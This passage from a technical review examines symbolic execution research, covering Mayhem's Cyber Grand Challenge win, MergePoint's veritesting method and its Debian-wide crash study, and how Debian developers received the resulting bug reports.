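Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues (2016) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, later tested similar techniques on programs that the Carnegie Mellon group had not chosen. In *(State of) The Art of War*, they rebuilt Mayhem's memory model and path ranking in angr. They ran the resulting system for up to 24 hours on each program from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's contest for automated hacking systems. Symbolic execution found crashes in 16 programs, an ordinary fuzzer in 68, and a combination of the two in 77. Symbolic execution tended to find crashes on short paths, because path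 explosion kept it from reaching deeper ones.

Their exploit generator, based on AEG, Mayhem and a similar system, succeeded on only 4 of 126 programs, and their version of Q hardened two of those four exploits. The success rate slightly understates the method's ability, since the qualifying round required only crashes and many of the bugs were not exploitable. But the method also failed on some stack overflows because it could not search for a different path to the same bug. One program, for example, decoded its input through a separate branch for each possible character, so the path predicate fixed every byte that overflowed the buffer and the solver could not change any of them.

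ForAllSecure spent two years preparing Mayhem for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* mentions thousands of hours of work, much of it on symbolic execution, and the team also added fuzzing and automatic patching. In the final in August 2016, seven machines had to find, exploit and patch bugs in unfamiliar binaries without human help, and DARPA (2016) awarded Mayhem first place. The win shows that a descendant of the 2012 system could find bugs without anyone supplying a crashing input, which the 2012 paper had shown for only some of its programs. It is weaker evidence about the 2012 techniques themselves. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, attributes 67% of the bugs Mayhem found to fuzzing and 33% to symbolic execution, although symbolic execution had often led the fuzzer to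 the right part of the program. The score also depended on patching and strategy. Mayhem stopped submitting patches and exploits partway through and still won, partly because, as ForAllSecure's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge* explains, leaving a program unpatched carried no penalty if nobody attacked it. The contest also didn't test Mayhem on ordinary software, since the programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls, while Linux has over three hundred. In ForAllSecure's *The DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge With David Brumley*, Brumley called this an "artificial environment" and said the company had been adapting the technology to real Linux programs since about 2017.

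## What did veritesting add, and what did the Debian study find?

Mayhem explored one path at a time, so path explosion limited it just as it had limited AEG. Veritesting lets a symbolic execution tool cover many paths with one formula. Avgerinos and colleagues introduce it with a program that counts the letter B in a string of 100 characters, which in outline does this:

```
counter = 0
for each of the 100 characters:
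    if the character is B:
        counter = counter + 1
fail if counter equals 75
```

Two inputs, a string with 75 Bs and a string with none, are enough to run every line. But a tool that explores paths individually has 2^100 of them to cover, and only about one in five million leads to the failure. The group gave KLEE, Mayhem, S2E and Cloud9 an hour each, and none found the bug before running out of memory or time. With veritesting, MergePoint found it in 47 seconds and covered every path.

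The example suits veritesting unusually well, since the loop contains nothing but comparisons and additions.

### Many paths in one formula

Before veritesting, verification tools such as Saturn merged paths by turning whole stretches of code into single formulas, an approach known as static symbolic execution. This avoids path explosion, but it requires knowing how many times each loop will run and what the operating system will do, and the formulas can be too hard to solve. Ordinary symbolic execution avoids the first two difficulties by following the program as it runs. Veritesting starts in this ordinary mode and switches to the static one for code that is easy to summarise.

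The switch comes at a branch that depends on the input and could go either way. Mayhem would fork there. MergePoint takes four steps instead:

1. It recovers the control-flow graph, a map of the code ahead with an arrow for every possible jump. The map stops at system calls, at the boundaries of the current function and at instructions the tool doesn't recognise.
2. It marks transition points, where ordinary execution will resume. If the map is complete, one point is enough: the first place where all the paths meet again. Otherwise MergePoint also marks the places where the map runs out. It then unrolls each loop, writing out the body as many times as the loop runs on the current input, and adds a transition point for inputs that would keep the loop going.
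3. It summarises all the paths from the branch to the transition points in formulas.
4. It starts one ordinary execution from each transition point that the program can reach.

The map may be wrong, because jumps in a binary can be hard to predict, so MergePoint uses the solver to check whether any input bypasses all the transition points. If one does, it adds an execution for the missing paths. If one of the four steps fails, MergePoint forks as Mayhem would.

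The third step is easiest to see on a small program:

```
if x > 1:
    y = 42
else if x < 42:
    y = 17
```

(This follows the paper's figure. The version printed in its text sets y to 1 on the first branch.)

Let y₀ be the value of y before the program starts, and let ite(c, a, b) mean "a if c is true, otherwise b". The first branch gives y the value ite(x > 1, 42, ⊥), where ⊥ stands for inputs that don't take that branch. The other side gives ite(x > 1, ⊥, ite(x < 42, 17, y₀)). Where the paths meet, MergePoint replaces each ⊥ with the value from the other side:

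y = ite(x > 1, 42, ite(x < 42, 17, y₀))

A single execution can now continue with this value of y. The y₀ case can never happen because any number that isn't above 1 is below 42, so MergePoint's check for impossible paths should remove it.

In the counting program, each pass through the loop changes the counter to ite(character is B, counter + 1, counter). After 100 passes there is still only one execution, and the solver has to find characters that make the counter 75. The old counter's expression appears twice in the new one, so the formula would double in length on every pass if MergePoint wrote it out in full. To avoid this, MergePoint stores each distinct expression once and refers back to it, a technique called hash-consing.

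Veritesting depends heavily on hash-consing. The group's first version lacked it and did not improve code coverage. In a later test with five minutes per program, veritesting without hash-consing covered 24.2% of the code, compared with 26.8% for ordinary symbolic execution. With hash-consing, veritesting covered 29.6% and ordinary symbolic execution covered 29.0%.

### The comparison on 1,023 programs

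The best evidence for veritesting comes from running MergePoint with and without it. The researchers chose 1,023 programs from the standard directories of a Debian installation, all of which read a file or standard input, and tested each for 30 minutes.

| | Veritesting off | Veritesting on |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 76 | 148 |
| Programs with bugs | 49 | 69 |
| Average code coverage | 34.71% | 40.02% |
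| Share of time spent in the solver | 19% | 63% |
| Share of analyses that timed out | 1.2% | 6.4% |

Veritesting almost doubled the number of bugs MergePoint found, but it missed 13 of the 76 that MergePoint found without it. Coverage rose on 446 programs, fell on 206 and stayed the same on the other 371. Someone with enough computing time would do best to run MergePoint both with and without veritesting.

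The advantage also takes time to appear. The gap in coverage was less than one percentage point in the five-minute test and more than five points after half an hour.

The table shows that without veritesting, MergePoint spends most of its time running similar paths again and again. Veritesting reduces the number of executions but gives the solver much harder formulas. Avgerinos and colleagues looked at the programs where veritesting changed coverage by more than five points in either direction. The solver took 30% of the time in the programs where veritesting helped most and 73% in those where it helped least. On md5sum, which computes checksums, the solver took over 90% of the time and coverage fell. The researchers suggest that a future version could predict which paths are worth merging.

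They also tried veritesting on Coreutils, which other groups had been testing with symbolic execution since KLEE. Veritesting found crashes in two programs, both caused by a nine-year-old bug in shared code for reading time zones. The paper's results table lists this as two bugs. Such double counting matters much more in the Debian study.

### The Debian study

The researchers downloaded every program in the main collections of two Debian versions, Wheezy and Sid (the development version, also called unstable). They removed duplicates and, according to the patent application by Avgerinos, Rebert and Brumley (2015), *Methods and Systems for Automatically Testing Software*, binaries that did not run. That left 33,248 binaries.

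Nobody could write instructions for that many programs, so every program got the same kinds of input: three command-line arguments of up to 10, 2 and 2 bytes, plus a file and standard input of up to 24 bytes each. MergePoint analysed the Wheezy programs once and the Sid programs twice, the second time with a 2,100-byte file that could trigger larger buffer overflows. Each analysis took less than 15 minutes.

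In 9,517 of the programs, MergePoint never reached a branch that depended on the input, so it had no alternative paths to explore. Some of these programs may need a network connection or a longer argument to reach such a branch. MergePoint therefore explored 23,731 programs, still far more than earlier research on symbolic execution had covered.

MergePoint produced about 200 million test cases and over 2.3 million crashes. Avgerinos and colleagues grouped the crashes by stack hash, a fingerprint of the chain of function calls active when a program crashes. They counted crashes with the same hash as one bug, which gave 11,687 "distinct bugs" in 4,379 programs.

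This method can count too many bugs or too few. If a faulty function has five callers, one mistake may produce five fingerprints, and a mistake in a shared library can turn up in dozens of programs. Two mistakes in the same function may also share a fingerprint, and an overflow can overwrite the stack, which makes the fingerprint unreliable. The figure of 11,687 is best read as a count of crashes with different fingerprints. Fixing them all would probably take far fewer repairs, judging by the duplicates developers found when the group reported a sample.

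The paper is also inconsistent about how much computing the study took. Its text gives 18 CPU-months, or about 47 million seconds, but its results table gives 235.6 million seconds, or about seven and a half years. The lower figure fits the experiments as described, because some 79,000 analyses of under 15 minutes each could take at most 71 million seconds. The table may include other runs, since the abstract says that MergePoint was running daily, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also estimates that each distinct crash would have cost $0.28 on Amazon's cloud service. This estimate seems to use the lower figure too, because it implies a price of 25 cents per processor-hour over 18 months but only 5 cents over seven and a half years.

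Few of the crashes were demonstrably dangerous. In 224 of them, the user's input had overwritten a saved instruction pointer, and the group confirmed exploits that open a shell for 152, or 1.3% of the distinct crashes. Some of the others may be exploitable in ways that MergePoint could not handle, such as through the heap. But a program can also crash just from trying to read an invalid address, which often lets an attacker do nothing more than crash the program.

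### How Debian's developers responded

The group started reporting crashes in June 2013, a year before it presented the paper. In the Mayhem Team's *Reporting 1.2K crashes* (2013), posted to Debian's developer mailing list, Rebert asked how to file about 1,200 bug reports without making anyone angry. The message calls the system Mayhem, though the 2014 paper counts the reports among MergePoint's results. The team had limited itself to one crash per program and five per package, and reproduced every crash on a fresh installation of Sid. Each report included the input that caused the crash.

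The developers mostly welcomed the reports. Russ Allbery expected that most of the crashes would be hard to exploit but was "very happy to see them reported and fixed". The main practical complaint was about timing. Rebert had offered to warn each maintainer privately a week before making a bug public, but Lisandro Pérez Meyer (2013) asked for at least two weeks. The team agreed to two, as its notice to one package's maintainers shows (Rebert, 2013, *Bug report on opensm*). About 20% of the maintainers' addresses turned out to be public mailing lists, so warnings sent to them were not private. Rebert called this unfortunate and hoped that most of the bugs would not be security critical.

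Several people were unhappy that they could not have the tool. Pérez Meyer argued that without the source code Debian could not be sure that the testing was correct or the crashes reproducible. The inputs attached to the reports largely dealt with that worry, and by 2014 nobody had marked a report as unreproducible on Debian's bug tracker. Jake Edge (2013) made a better argument in *Mayhem finds 1200 bugs*, an article for the Linux news site LWN. If developers could run the tool themselves, he wrote, they would find and fix such bugs in the normal course of their work instead of receiving 1,200 reports at once. He added that public money had helped to pay for the tool. Rebert's partial answer to the number of reports was to keep only one open per project and analyse the program again after each fix.

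The limits on reporting did not eliminate duplicates. Aron Xu, a maintainer, received a separate email for each of several programs, although the team's own crash data showed that all the crashes came from one library. James Bonfield, the developer of io-lib, a library for DNA sequencing data, traced one crash there to the way a program handled its arguments and all the others to the same missing error check, as he explained in *Report of systematic screen for crashes in Debian* (Charles, 2013).

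On a separate mailing list for security specialists, members discussed how many of the bugs were vulnerabilities. Allbery thought the "vast majority" were robustness issues, because they involved input that an attacker could not feasibly control, such as command-line options. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat, who expected to assign the official vulnerability numbers, hoped that fewer than 10% of the bugs would need one.

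Rebert agreed that most of the bugs had no security implications. The team had not tested network connections, which left two kinds of crash to worry about: those in programs that run with higher privileges than the person who started them, and those caused by opening a file from an untrusted source. The team had not yet checked for the first kind. Rebert said the programs' own developers were best placed to judge these crashes, but he called leaving the work to them "an unsatisfying solution". An exploit does not show whether an attacker could ever supply the input, so developers still had to do work that automatic exploit generation was supposed to spare them.

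Rebert also said that Mayhem had generated "a couple of exploits" from the crashes. Edge nevertheless wrongly wrote in his article that every crash could be used to execute arbitrary code. The 2014 paper reported 152 exploits, and the later analysis of Sid with longer files may account for much of the increase.

By the time of the 2014 paper, the group had reported 1,043 crashes and Debian had fixed 162. The group now spent more time finding the right developers and disclosing bugs responsibly than finding the bugs. The number of fixes rose to 202 in August 2014, according to Avgerinos's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs*. *Technical Perspective*, a 2016 commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the number as 229. If the group filed no more reports after the first 1,043, about 22% had led to a fix. Many of these projects depend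 on volunteers, who may reasonably have had more urgent work than fixing a crash that only an unusual argument can trigger.

Computer scientists were more enthusiastic. The paper won an ACM Distinguished Paper Award, according to Avgerinos's home page. *Technical Perspective* called the work a "landmark" and concluded that symbolic execution had "come out of its infancy" and was now a viable way to test real software without help from the user. The Debian study supports this if "viable" means that the tool runs on almost anything and finds real bugs, but it doesn't show that the testing was thorough. In the controlled comparison, veritesting left about 60% of the code unexecuted, although that figure includes library code that some programs could never reach.

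### Would a fuzzer have done as well?

Avgerinos and colleagues compared MergePoint only with other symbolic execution tools, so their paper doesn't show how many of the bugs a fuzzer would have found. The group's thirteen-minute test from June 2012, which found 52 bugs in 1,168 Debian programs, suggests that a fuzzer might have found a large share of them. MergePoint with veritesting found 148 bugs in a similar set of 1,023 programs, but it ran for half an hour on each, or more than 500 processor-hours in total. The comparison is rough because the sets of programs and the methods of counting differ.

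In a direct comparison by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues in 2016, the fuzzer found crashes in far more programs than ordinary symbolic execution did. The researchers illustrate the difference with a program that has three copying operations. The first, like Molnar's example, goes wrong only on one 32-bit number, which favours a solver. The second is safe, and symbolic execution can prove it.

The third copying operation comes after a loop that counts how often the letter Z appears in 100 characters, and it overflows if the count is between 8 and 16. The loop has too many paths for ordinary symbolic execution to explore, but the researchers expect a fuzzer to find the overflow by random testing. The loop is almost the same as the one in the veritesting paper, and merging its paths should work just as well here. But random testing is much more likely to find this bug, since any of nine counts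 will trigger it, while the original program fails only on exactly 75 Bs. Which method works better therefore depends on how precise an input the bug requires, and much of the later success came from combining fuzzing with symbolic execution, as in Mayhem's 2016 contest entry.

Path explosion remains a problem. *Veritesting Challenges in Symbolic Execution of Java*, a later paper that applies the technique to Java, calls veritesting promising but still describes scaling symbolic execution to industrial programs as an open problem. In his doctoral thesis, *Boosting Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Detection*, Tu (2025) set out to identify the limits of symbolic execution in finding vulnerabilities, and one of his proposals was a new memory model.
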